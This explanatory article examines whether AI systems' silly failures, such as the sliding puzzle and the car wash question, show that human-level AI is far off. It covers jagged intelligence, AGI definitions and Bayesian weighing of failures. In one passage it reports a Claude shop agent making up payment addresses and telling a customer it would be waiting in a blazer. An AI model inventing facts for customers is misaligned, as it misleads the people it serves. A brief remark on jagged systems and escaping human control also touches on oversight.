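# Do silly failures by AI systems show that human-level AI is far off?

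## Silly failures and the two ways of reading them

A silly failure is a mistake an AI system makes on a task most people would find easy, even though the same system does much harder things well. For example, a program that solves competition mathematics problems may misread an analogue clock. Some researchers take such failures as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of mental tasks, is a long way off. Others expect AI to speed up research and take over a good deal of work while still making errors that no competent person would make. They disagree partly because they define AGI differently.

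### Models, agents and benchmarks

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, or "models" for short. A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple computing units joined by adjustable connections called weights. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how developers train one. The network receives text with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. An algorithm called back-propagation then calculates how much to change each weight to make the missing word more probable. Developers repeat this over web pages, books and video transcripts. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had about 175 billion weights.

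This training produces a program that continues text fluently. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Human workers choose the best of several answers, and their choices guide the next round of training. For subjects where a computer can check the answer, developers also use reinforcement learning. For example, the model attempts thousands of mathematics problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct results. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor.

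A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. For example, GSM-8K contains over eight thousand primary-school word problems, and FrontierMath ranges from undergraduate exercises to research questions. Comparing a model with people on a benchmark requires a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same task under the same conditions. Even then the comparison can mislead because, as Mitchell notes, tests for people are designed on the assumption that the test-taker has not memorised large portions of the internet.

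### Failures beside feats

Early in 2025 Kaj Sotala gave five leading models a sliding puzzle with six named pieces on a three-by-three board and asked them to reach a target arrangement in the fewest moves. Sotala (2025) reports in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7, running as a reasoning model, slid a piece into an occupied square and drew boards on which pieces vanished and came back. The other four models each made an illegal diagonal move at least once. One of them, GPT-4.5, gave 30 moves as the minimum, though the puzzle could be solved in 15. People also find it hard to work out the shortest solution, but they have no trouble keeping all the pieces on the board.

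Then Sotala changed the order of the questions, first asking Claude how to solve such puzzles in general and then giving it the same board. Claude named a suitable algorithm, then wrote and ran code that found the 15-move solution. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. Claude's first attempt was a poor guide to its competence, since the same model solved the same puzzle after a slightly different start.

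Agents mix success and failure in odder ways. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, describes an example in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. Anthropic had Claude run a small shop for its staff, choosing the stock, setting the prices and dealing with customers. Toner finds it remarkable that this worked at all. Yet Claude passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sometimes made up the address where customers should send payment, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. It also told one customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

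The contrast continued in 2026. In *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, a New York Times story, Metz (2026) recalls that AI from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and that a few months later, when a man needed to get his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, leading chatbots advised him to walk. In March 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of hundreds of gamelike puzzles that come without instructions. An average person can solve all of them without training, but the leading systems mastered none when the benchmark was released. Yet models were by then already producing correct solutions to open problems in mathematics, as the sceptics Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus acknowledge in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*.

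### From Moravec's paradox to jagged intelligence

The puzzle is older than language models. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers could fairly easily get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but could hardly give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He thought people find seeing and moving effortless because evolution has refined these abilities for something like a billion years. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thought it only seems difficult because people have not yet mastered it. The observation became known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives the example that machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at picking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

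Nobody has tested the paradox, though, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan complains in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). AI researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving those out makes it seem that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines. This weakens the case for using the paradox as a forecasting rule. Erdil makes the more modest claim that a task's difficulty for people correlates at best weakly with its difficulty for AI, and later discussion of jaggedness depends only on that claim.

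The term "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The paper describes a frontier of AI ability, with tasks that seem similarly difficult falling on either side. Some consultants worked unaided, some used OpenAI's GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after a short introduction to it. Across 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced results of more than 40% higher quality than those without it. On a business problem that the researchers had selected as too hard for GPT-4, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. Because the researchers chose that problem deliberately, the 19-point gap measures the harm from misjudging where the frontier lies, not how much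 consulting work lies beyond it.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, later used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a social media post on 25 July 2024 to describe models that solve complex mathematics problems but get "very dumb problems" wrong. His example was a model's failure to say which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. In *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consulting study, replied within three minutes with a link to the study, and that Karpathy then wondered whether he had come across the phrase before. O'Toole thinks the study probably inspired Karpathy.

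Even so, the meaning had shifted. The consulting study was about which tasks to hand to a machine, whereas Karpathy was contrasting the machine itself with the human brain. He wrote that much of the brain's knowledge and skill is "highly correlated" and improves together from birth to adulthood. Both senses remain in use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economics paper, stays close to the consulting study's sense. It argues that adoption depends on whether users can find the regions where a model is reliable, as well as on how good the model is on average.

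Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, have tried to turn the metaphor into a measurement. For each task they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ* and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Morris and colleagues cap extreme values, for instance at 3 and −3, and define a jaggedness index as the standard deviation of the *z* values across tasks. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gets a *z* value of 1.99 on a mathematics competition, against an expert baseline, and −1.02 on a set of visual puzzles. With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the values, about 1.5. They offer the numbers as an illustration of the method.

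Their definition makes jaggedness relative to people, so a model with the same peaks and valleys as the human population would count as smooth. It also separates jaggedness from ability, since a system that was equally bad at everything would have an index of zero. Someone asking how close a model is to human level therefore also needs to know its capability floor, the level it reaches even in its weakest areas.

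### The deficit reading and the strangeness reading

Hardly anyone disputes that models are jagged. The dispute is over what one may infer from it. On what can be called the deficit reading, a silly failure is the symptom of a missing ability:

1. Tasks that people find easy, such as keeping track of an object or ignoring an irrelevant remark, require some understanding of what the words describe.
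2. The model fails at such tasks while succeeding at harder ones, so its successes must come from something narrower, such as similarity to its training data.
3. AGI would have to cope with situations unlike those in training, and for that it would need the understanding that the model lacks.
4. So AGI is far off.

Mitchell defends most of this. Her evidence includes a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school word problems, such as that five of the kiwis in a count were a bit smaller than average, and every model they tested did substantially worse. She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they do much worse on cases unlike those in their training. She concludes that whatever internal models of the world these systems have, they "are not like ours", but she doesn't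 predict when AGI will arrive.

Sotala states the argument most explicitly and adds an unusual qualification. AI companies might fix all the reported failures as soon as they read about them, Sotala writes, but a future model that passed the same tests would provide no evidence that AGI was near. This is reasonable, because once a puzzle is public, developers can train on it, and it no longer tests generalisation. But it also means that only new tasks could count against the deficit reading, and its defenders should be willing to say which kinds of task would.

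Sotala concludes that AGI needs a breakthrough, which is a weaker claim than saying it is far off, because breakthroughs can come quickly. The stronger claim needs a further premise about the pace of research. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supplies one. It lists everyday blunders, such as a model's failure to grasp that an event in 2025 could not have caused one in 2024, and adds that progress looks slow and incremental. The date in the title depends heavily on that premise about progress, which no list of blunders can establish.

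The strangeness reading starts from the pattern of errors:

1. In people, abilities tend to go together, so someone who fails an easy task will probably fail related harder ones.
2. Machine abilities do not go together in the same way.
3. A model's failure on an easy task therefore says little about whether it can do a given hard one.
4. The effects that would change the world, such as faster research and the automation of much paid work, depend on hard tasks.
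5. So a silly failure says little about how near those effects are.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman insight with errors few humans would make, sometimes within a single domain. They reject the linear picture in which AI climbs one scale from below human level to above it. Toner criticises a well-known chart that uses such a scale, labelling successive OpenAI models "preschooler", "elementary schooler" and "smart high schooler" and extending the line to an automated researcher. She thinks AI may stay jagged and still be very disruptive in the short run. On the premise about machine errors, Schneier and Sanders (2025) offer a description rather than measurements in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. They write that people's mistakes cluster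 at the edges of their knowledge and often come with an "I don't know", while a model's occur anywhere, in the same confident tone as its correct answers.

Mitchell accepts that premise, writing that skill at one thing predicts skill at similar things in people but not in AI. She treats this unhuman pattern as evidence that AI lacks something, while Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat it as a reason to stop measuring AI against humans. But if, as they argue, failure on easy tasks predicts little about hard ones, then success on one hard task also predicts little about the next. Anyone who dismisses the walking advice on these grounds therefore can't cite the Olympiad result as proof of general ability.

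Mollick argues in *The Shape of AI* (2025) that hard tasks can't be considered on their own, because a system is only as functional as its worst components. Real work mixes hard steps with easy ones, and an easy step that the model can't do becomes a bottleneck for the whole process, however well the rest goes.

Someone assessing a particular failure can start by deciding what "human-level" means and what the failure could show about it. They can then check that the failure is real, compare it with the errors people make, find its cause and see whether newer models still fail in the same way. After that, they can turn to practical questions, such as how much these errors hurt performance on long tasks and whether the errors prevent AI from speeding up research or taking over paid work.

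## Decide what "human-level" means and what a failure could show

Researchers use "human-level AI" and "AGI" for several milestones. Some mean a system that reaches a set standard on most mental tasks. Others mean one that has the full range of human mental abilities, one that can do most paid work, or one that can carry out AI research by itself. The same silly failure can be strong evidence that a model falls short of one definition and irrelevant to another, so we need to choose a definition before we can say what the failure shows.

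### What each milestone requires

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind grade AI systems by comparing them with people, on a scale they call "Levels of AGI". An "Emerging" AGI does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" AGI the 90th and a "Virtuoso" AGI the 99th.

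A system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to earn it, including "metacognitive" tasks such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. A single silly failure therefore cannot rule out Competent AGI, and a model could fail one kind of task every time and still qualify. Failures are evidence against it when they occur across many kinds of task or suggest a metacognitive weakness. For example, when Claude made up a payment address for its shop, it apparently did not notice that it lacked a fact and should ask.

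In their 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues describe the levels as a floor of general capability with peaks rising above it. That sounds stricter than the 2023 rule, because one persistently weak area is enough to lower a floor, while the rule lets a system keep its level despite some weak areas. Anyone who says that AI has or hasn't reached the human floor should say whether they mean every ability or most of them. The question hardly arose under DeepMind's own rating in 2025, because that year's revision of the scale still put AI at Emerging, as Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?*

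*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is stricter about weaknesses. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores ten broad abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10%, and only a system that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, which includes remembering what a user discussed the day before.

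Under this definition, a missing ability rules out AGI, but one wrong answer does not, because an ability covers many tasks and competent people get some of them wrong. A wrong answer is only a sign that the ability may be missing, and a grader would have to try reworded and similar questions to find out. Even then the result can be unclear. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, points out that Hendrycks and colleagues never state whether prompted performance is enough. Claude failed Sotala's sliding puzzle without any hints but solved it after a question about general methods, and the definition does not settle which attempt a grader should count.

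Nor is it obvious how much a missing ability should cost. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores, which lets a strength make up for a weakness in the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with the generalised mean of the *n* scores *s*:

*M*ₚ = [(1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢᵖ]^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the lowest scores pull the result down more. GPT-5 gets 58% at *p* = 1 (Fourati's copy of the scores totals one point more than the published figure), 16% at *p* = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, and 0% at *p* = −1. The 16% is above zero only because Fourati replaces the zero for memory with a tiny positive number.

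Fourati's preferred figure, 24%, averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1. Fourati supports it by noting that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. That is weak support, since there is no reason for the percentage of puzzles solved to match a percentage of human ability. But the exercise does show that people can use practically the same ten scores to conclude either that GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI or that it is nowhere near.

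In a later DeepMind proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) avoid the single total. For each of ten faculties, they would measure where a system falls in the human distribution, using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They write that a system below the median on any faculty would probably struggle in some real situations, but they do not make the median a pass mark for AGI. They would also test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so Claude would count as able to solve a sliding puzzle if it could write and run code that solves it.

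OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Failing a trick question that nobody would pay to have answered is irrelevant to this definition, unless the same weakness would also cause failures in paid work. Claude's sale of metal cubes at a loss is relevant, because buying and pricing stock is somebody's job. It is still only evidence, because the definition requires outperforming humans at most such work, not all of it. Under some definitions, even cognitive gaps don't matter. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered treating AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and they object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI's new principles focus less on a future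 AGI than its 2018 charter did.

The last milestone is the automation of AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system "Recursive AI" if it can do all of AI research and development without human input and so produce markedly better systems. They stress that it could come before or after AGI. Misreading a clock doesn't count against such a system unless its research involves reading clocks. But because it must work without people, a system that regularly gets stuck on an easy but necessary step, such as noticing that an experiment has used the wrong data, has not reached the milestone, however good its ideas are. Speeding up research with people still involved is much easier. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that is especially good at programming could do this even if it had few research ideas of its own, because writing and running code takes up so much of the work.

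Most of these definitions include reliability only indirectly, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes it central. In a definition quoted in Morris and colleagues' 2023 survey, he requires intelligence that is flexible and general, with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Under that definition, frequent silly failures count directly against a model, even if it can do every task some of the time. This helps explain why Marcus, who has collected such failures for years, gives them more weight than people who define AGI by the best a system can do.

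### The dispute in *Nature*

In a comment published in *Nature* in early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that language models already have human-level general intelligence. In an account for the University of California, Johnson explains that they look for breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within each). They do not require perfection or mastery of every task, since no person has either, or that a machine think as people do.

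Chen and his co-authors judge AI models by the kind of evidence people accept for one another's general intelligence. Models can pass as human in conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. Models also win olympiad medals and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields. Chen and his co-authors don't require the further step of revolutionary discoveries, since few people make any. As for errors, they reply that people have false memories and biases too, and nobody concludes from these that people lack general intelligence.

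The engineer Karthik Duraisamy, in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, finds one of their questions especially useful. The usual definition of AGI refers to the tasks "a human" can do, and they ask which human that is. No individual could match a composite of the best mathematician, nurse and novelist. Duraisamy accepts that models still fail at some things, but proposes treating jagged expert-level competence as a separate milestone, which he thinks AI has reached.

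Other academics objected within days. In the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the old example of a look-up table that stores a suitable reply to every possible typed input. It would pass any written test, yet no one would call it intelligent. Maudlin thinks good answers are better evidence of intelligence in people than in computers, because we know other people produce theirs roughly as we do. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and his co-authors shift their definition. They begin with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but they call it a bias towards humans when critics say that some of those tasks need a body.

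In a published reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues say the comment confuses benchmark success with general intelligence. They argue that "AGI" originally meant flexible competence that holds up in unfamiliar situations, whereas benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and companies can train on the questions or close imitations of them. They also cite an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while the models still gave confident ratings.

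Quattrociocchi and colleagues add economic evidence, such as an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. This is less persuasive because businesses can be slow to use a capable system for legal or social reasons, and an estimate made in 2025 is weak evidence about later models. The experiment with news sources is better evidence because it compares people and models directly, although it covers only one kind of judgement.

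Chen and his co-authors are right that human-level intelligence shouldn't require meeting a standard no person could meet. But human errors show only that general intelligence is compatible with some errors, not that it is compatible with any number of them or with errors on things every adult gets right. To defend their conclusion against a particular silly failure, they would need to know how often the model makes such errors and how often people do.

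Part of the dispute would remain even then, because the two sides disagree about whether the underlying process matters. Morris and colleagues' 2023 paper defines AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Under that definition, a bizarre mistake is just another failed task. Maudlin, like Quattrociocchi and colleagues, thinks a bizarre mistake can reveal more than a correct answer, because many different processes produce the correct answer and far fewer produce that particular mistake. The mistake may show that the machine works differently from a person, but a further argument is needed to show that it therefore cannot reach the same results.

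In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts Marcus's reply that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". A screenshot of a silly failure would not have refuted Huang, because his claim was not specific enough for the failure to contradict.

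### Danger without an "AGI moment"

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, co-wrote Hendrycks's definition, as did Marcus. In February 2026 he told the India AI Impact Summit that asking when AGI will arrive may be the wrong question. If abilities stay jagged, he said, there may never be an "AGI moment" at which machines match people. Das reports in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills* that Bengio expects systems that are "extremely stupid and weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands". The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio was presenting, gives the example of an AI agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software during a competition.

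On this view, a chatbot's advice to walk to a repair shop should not reassure someone worried about cyberattacks. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Cyberwarfare AI" and "Pandemic AI" separately from AGI and note that either could come before it.

Still, weaknesses can limit the danger. Morris and colleagues point out that a very jagged system may need people to fill in for the abilities it lacks, which would make it less likely to escape human control. They also think that a system's strongest abilities do little for it if its weakest are too poor, since most goals take at least some memory and planning to achieve. Bengio's warning is therefore more convincing for deliberate misuse, where a person can supply the common sense the machine lacks, than for a machine acting alone, which would have to get the easy steps right itself.

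### Putting a number on unevenness

If jaggedness matters in its own right, it would help to know whether models are becoming more or less jagged. The jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues is meant for this. It is the standard deviation of the *z* values described earlier, which they cap so that one vastly superhuman skill does not swamp everything else. For *N* tasks with a mean of *z̄*, the index *J* is:

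*J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)²]

Their example uses two of Google's models and two benchmarks, the mathematics competition AIME 2025 and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. People average 64.2% on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, so its *z* value is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8, or −1.02. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%, so its *z* value is 0.47.

| Model | Mathematics *z* | Visual puzzles *z* | Mean *z* | *J* |
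|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks, and its performance is less uneven because it improved more on the puzzles than on the mathematics. But two benchmarks can only illustrate the method, and their human baselines differ because only the mathematics baseline comes from experts.

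A rising index does not mean that AGI is getting further away, because the index can rise when a model improves. If Gemini 3 Pro's mathematics score had risen to the cap of 3 while its puzzle score stayed the same, its index would have risen from 0.91 to about 1.27, even though the model had not become worse at anything. The lowest *z* value is a better measure of a model's weakest area.

One failure also makes little difference on this scale. On a set of 100 puzzles with the same human spread, one more wrong answer lowers the score by one point and the *z* value by 0.04. Averages can also hide silly failures altogether. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) note in *On the Measure of a Model* that two systems with equal averages may behave quite differently, one failing only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. They recommend plotting success against difficulty, which would show a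 cluster of silly failures as a dip at the easy end. But tasks that are easy for people may be hard for machines, so the result would depend on whether the plot used difficulty for people or for machines.

### How far one failure should change a belief

Most definitions, then, make a silly failure a piece of evidence rather than a disproof. Bayes' rule gives its strength. Call the two possibilities "far" and "near", with some agreed definition of AGI and some agreed number of years as the boundary. Then:

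P(far | failure) = P(failure | far) × P(far) / [P(failure | far) × P(far) + P(failure | near) × P(near)]

P(failure | far) means the probability of seeing the failure if AGI is far off. The numbers that follow are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose someone starts with even odds, 50% for each possibility, and thinks there is a 95% chance of seeing a failure like this if AGI is far and an 80% chance if it is near. After the failure, the probability that AGI is far is

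0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.54.

The failure raises the person's belief from 50% to 54%. If they thought systems close to AGI would rarely make such a mistake, and put the chance at 20% instead of 80%, their belief would rise to 83%.

People who agree about the failure can still draw very different conclusions from it, because they disagree about how likely a system close to AGI would be to fail that way. Debating that probability is more productive than sharing more examples of failures. On the deficit reading, such a system should seldom fail easy tasks, so the probability is nearer 20%. On the strangeness reading, it may well keep making odd mistakes, so the probability is nearer 80%. A low figure is easier to defend under Hendrycks's definition of AGI, which requires a system to match an educated adult in every ability, than under one that only requires it to do most tasks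 well.

More failures strengthen the case only if they are separate pieces of evidence. Suppose each failure is 95% likely if human-level AI is far off and 80% likely if it isn't. Five independent failures would then raise the probability that it is far off from 50% to 70%. But a model may fail five versions of the same riddle for a single reason, and those five failures would then count for little more than one. Researchers call errors correlated when several models, or several runs of one model, go wrong on the same items.

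### Failures that people went looking for

The calculation also depends on how the failure became known. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and some enjoy looking for questions that chatbots get wrong. They share the funny answers and seldom share the correct ones. A reader who sees a failure that has spread online therefore learns only that someone found a question the model fails.

A reported failure may be very weak evidence, as another example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a model close to AGI fails 1% of easy questions and a model far from it fails 5%. If a researcher draws one easy question at random and the model fails it, the failure is five times as likely if the model is far from AGI, so someone who gave that a 50% chance should move to 83%. Now suppose 1,000 people each try a different question and publish only the failures. The chance that at least one of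 them finds a failure is 99.996% for the model close to AGI and practically 100% for the other. Readers would see a failure either way, so hearing of one should leave them at almost exactly 50%.

When questions are sampled at random, a result that includes a failure can even lower the probability of "far". With the same rates, suppose the researcher draws 100 easy questions and the model fails one. A model with a 1% error rate would fail one on average, while a model with a 5% rate would usually fail more. The probability of "far" therefore drops from 50% to about 8%. If the model fails five of the 100, the probability rises to about 98%. A screenshot of one failed question could come from either result, because it doesn't show how many questions the model got right.

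Following Burnell and colleagues' recommendations would produce such a count. They want a broad set of tasks that developers have not seen in advance, in varied formats, with some easy for people and some hard. They also warn that a system can give "wildly different results" when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps. A user who asks the same question ten times and posts the worst answer has therefore selected a failure.

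Hunting for failures is still useful. One verified example refutes the claim that a model never makes a certain mistake, and it can lead researchers to a weakness that a random sample would have missed. The length of the search also matters, since a failure on the first ordinary question is stronger evidence than one that took a week to find. The same caution applies to successes, because companies choose which results to announce and, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, sometimes train on material very close to the test.

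### Distance and time

A failure can show that an AI system lacks something human-level AI would need, which is evidence of how much remains to be done. How long that will take also depends on the speed of progress.

Hendrycks's scores show how hard it can be to get from one to the other. The total rose by 30 points between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would have taken about three more years. But long-term memory storage scored zero both times, and extending that trend would mean the ability never arrives. Neither projection is trustworthy, because an ability can stay at zero for years while researchers look for a method, then improve quickly once they have one. Gemini improved faster on the visual puzzles, going from well below the human average to above it in a single generation.

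Progress on a weak point can also matter more than its size suggests. Fourati considers a future model that matches GPT-5 except that its memory storage score is 30% instead of 0%. The ordinary average rises by only three points, but the geometric mean, which is lower when scores are uneven, rises from 16% to roughly 55%. If general ability depends on the weakest part, a system could look stuck for a long time and then come close to human level after one advance.

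Measuring how quickly AI improves requires giving comparable tests to successive models. Duraisamy writes that since 2023 he has paid more attention to how quickly models improve than to how good they are at any moment. That speed may also change. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that within a few years AI doing AI research will be the main influence on the pace of progress. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, models that still make silly mistakes could help researchers develop the abilities those models lack, and a long list of present failures would be a poor guide to how long human-level AI will take.

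## Check that the failure is real: the car wash question

In February 2026 people on social media began sharing a question that chatbots got wrong. It starts "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away", and then asks "Should I walk or drive?" The chatbots recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Several groups of researchers have since tested the question, so it is a good case for practising how to check a screenshot against measurements.

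Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the question to a post on the social network Mastodon, whose author got "walk" from Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, but it was circulating on X slightly earlier. 柯 (2026), in *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？*, published on a Taiwanese news site on 13 February, described a screenshot in which ChatGPT added that driving might get the car dirty on the way. But when a Taiwanese influencer tried the question, only ChatGPT recommended walking. Gemini recommended driving and asked whether the user planned to wash the car by telekinesis. Some readers reported that ChatGPT had got it right for them.

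### Ask the model again

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The easiest check is therefore to repeat the question. Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, did this with 53 of them. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich explains that each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason, with no other instructions. On a single run, 42 models chose "walk" and 11 chose "drive".

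Opper then asked every model ten more times. Only five were right in all ten runs: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models. Another 15 were right between one and eight times, and 33 were never right. In total, 106 of the 530 answers were correct, or 20%, compared with 21% on the single run. Wunderlich says the results "got worse" with repetition, but that is only because it is harder to be right ten times than once.

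Repetition did change which models looked competent. Kimi K2.5 passed the single run and then got five out of ten. GLM-4.7 failed the single run and then got six out of ten. Perplexity's Sonar passed the single run and then failed all ten. Its reasoning shows that the pass was an accident. Its stated reason was that driving 50 metres is cleaner than walking, because walking burns calories and producing food pollutes. In the later runs it gave the same argument but concluded "walk".

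Ten runs is still a small sample. A model that gives the right answer with probability *r* gets ten out of ten with probability *r*¹⁰, which is about 5% for *r* = 0.74. A perfect score is therefore good evidence only that the true rate is above roughly 74%. By the same arithmetic, a model with no correct answers could still have a true rate of up to about 26%. Wunderlich goes too far in concluding that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that never gave it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of them, and Jo got it to answer correctly most of the time by changing the instructions.

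### Ask people the same question

Many people defended the chatbots by saying that humans would fail too. Opper tested this through Rapidata, a company that collects answers from large numbers of people. Rapidata gave 10,000 people the question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better over ten runs, and GPT-5 did about as well, with seven correct answers out of ten. Wunderlich had expected people to score far higher.

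The two percentages do not measure quite the same thing, because GPT-5 answered ten times while 10,000 people answered once each. The human score could mean that most people would always get it right and a minority never would, or that everyone slips occasionally. Careless clicking probably explains some of the errors but not all of them. Random clicks would be right half the time, so carelessness alone would produce 28.5% wrong answers only if 57% of the participants clicked at random. Some people presumably treated the question as one about distance, as the models did.

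Forcing a choice makes the answers easy to count, but it rules out some sensible replies, such as asking where the car is. When a model has to choose, it can also matter a great deal whether it gives its reasons before or after the choice, as Jo found in a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the car wash question right 100 times out of 100 with short instructions that made it work through the situation first. Jo then put the same method inside the long instructions of a commercial interview-coaching product, which also told the model to "lead with specifics". The model was then right in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and in six of 20 with another. One reply began "Short answer: Walk." and went on to explain, correctly, that the car had to be at the car wash.

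### Is the question unfair?

Another defence is that the question is unclear because it never says where the car is. If the car were already at the car wash, walking would be right. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one person who called the question a "stupid and unclear example". Some suggested that a good assistant would ask for more information, but IBM researchers Chris Hay and Marina Danilevsky reply that users would soon tire of an assistant that kept asking what they meant.

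*The Car Wash Test*, an essay on the question, appeals to the rules of ordinary conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described. Listeners assume nothing unusual is going on unless the speaker mentions it, so they would assume that the car is with its owner and runs. Most people would surely understand a friend's question this way, since someone whose car was already at the car wash 50 metres away wouldn't ask whether to drive there.

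Jo's first study tests this objection. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times in each of several conditions, with the distance changed to 100 metres. Without further instructions, the model was never right. When Jo told it that the user was at home with a Honda Civic parked in the driveway, it was right six times out of 20. So unclear wording may explain some of the failures, but the other 14 times the model had been told where the car was and still recommended walking.

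Making the model write down its task before answering helped more. Jo borrowed a format that job applicants use in interviews, describing the situation, the task, the action and the result. With this format and no information about the parked car, Claude was right 17 times out of 20. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

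These are small samples from one model, and the replies were hard to score. Jo's first scoring program searched for the words "walk" and "drive", and because most replies discussed both options, it recorded a 0% success rate in every condition. Jo had to rewrite it to look for recommendations. A surprising failure rate sometimes comes from faulty grading, so it helps to read a few of the answers before believing the number.

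### Change one fact

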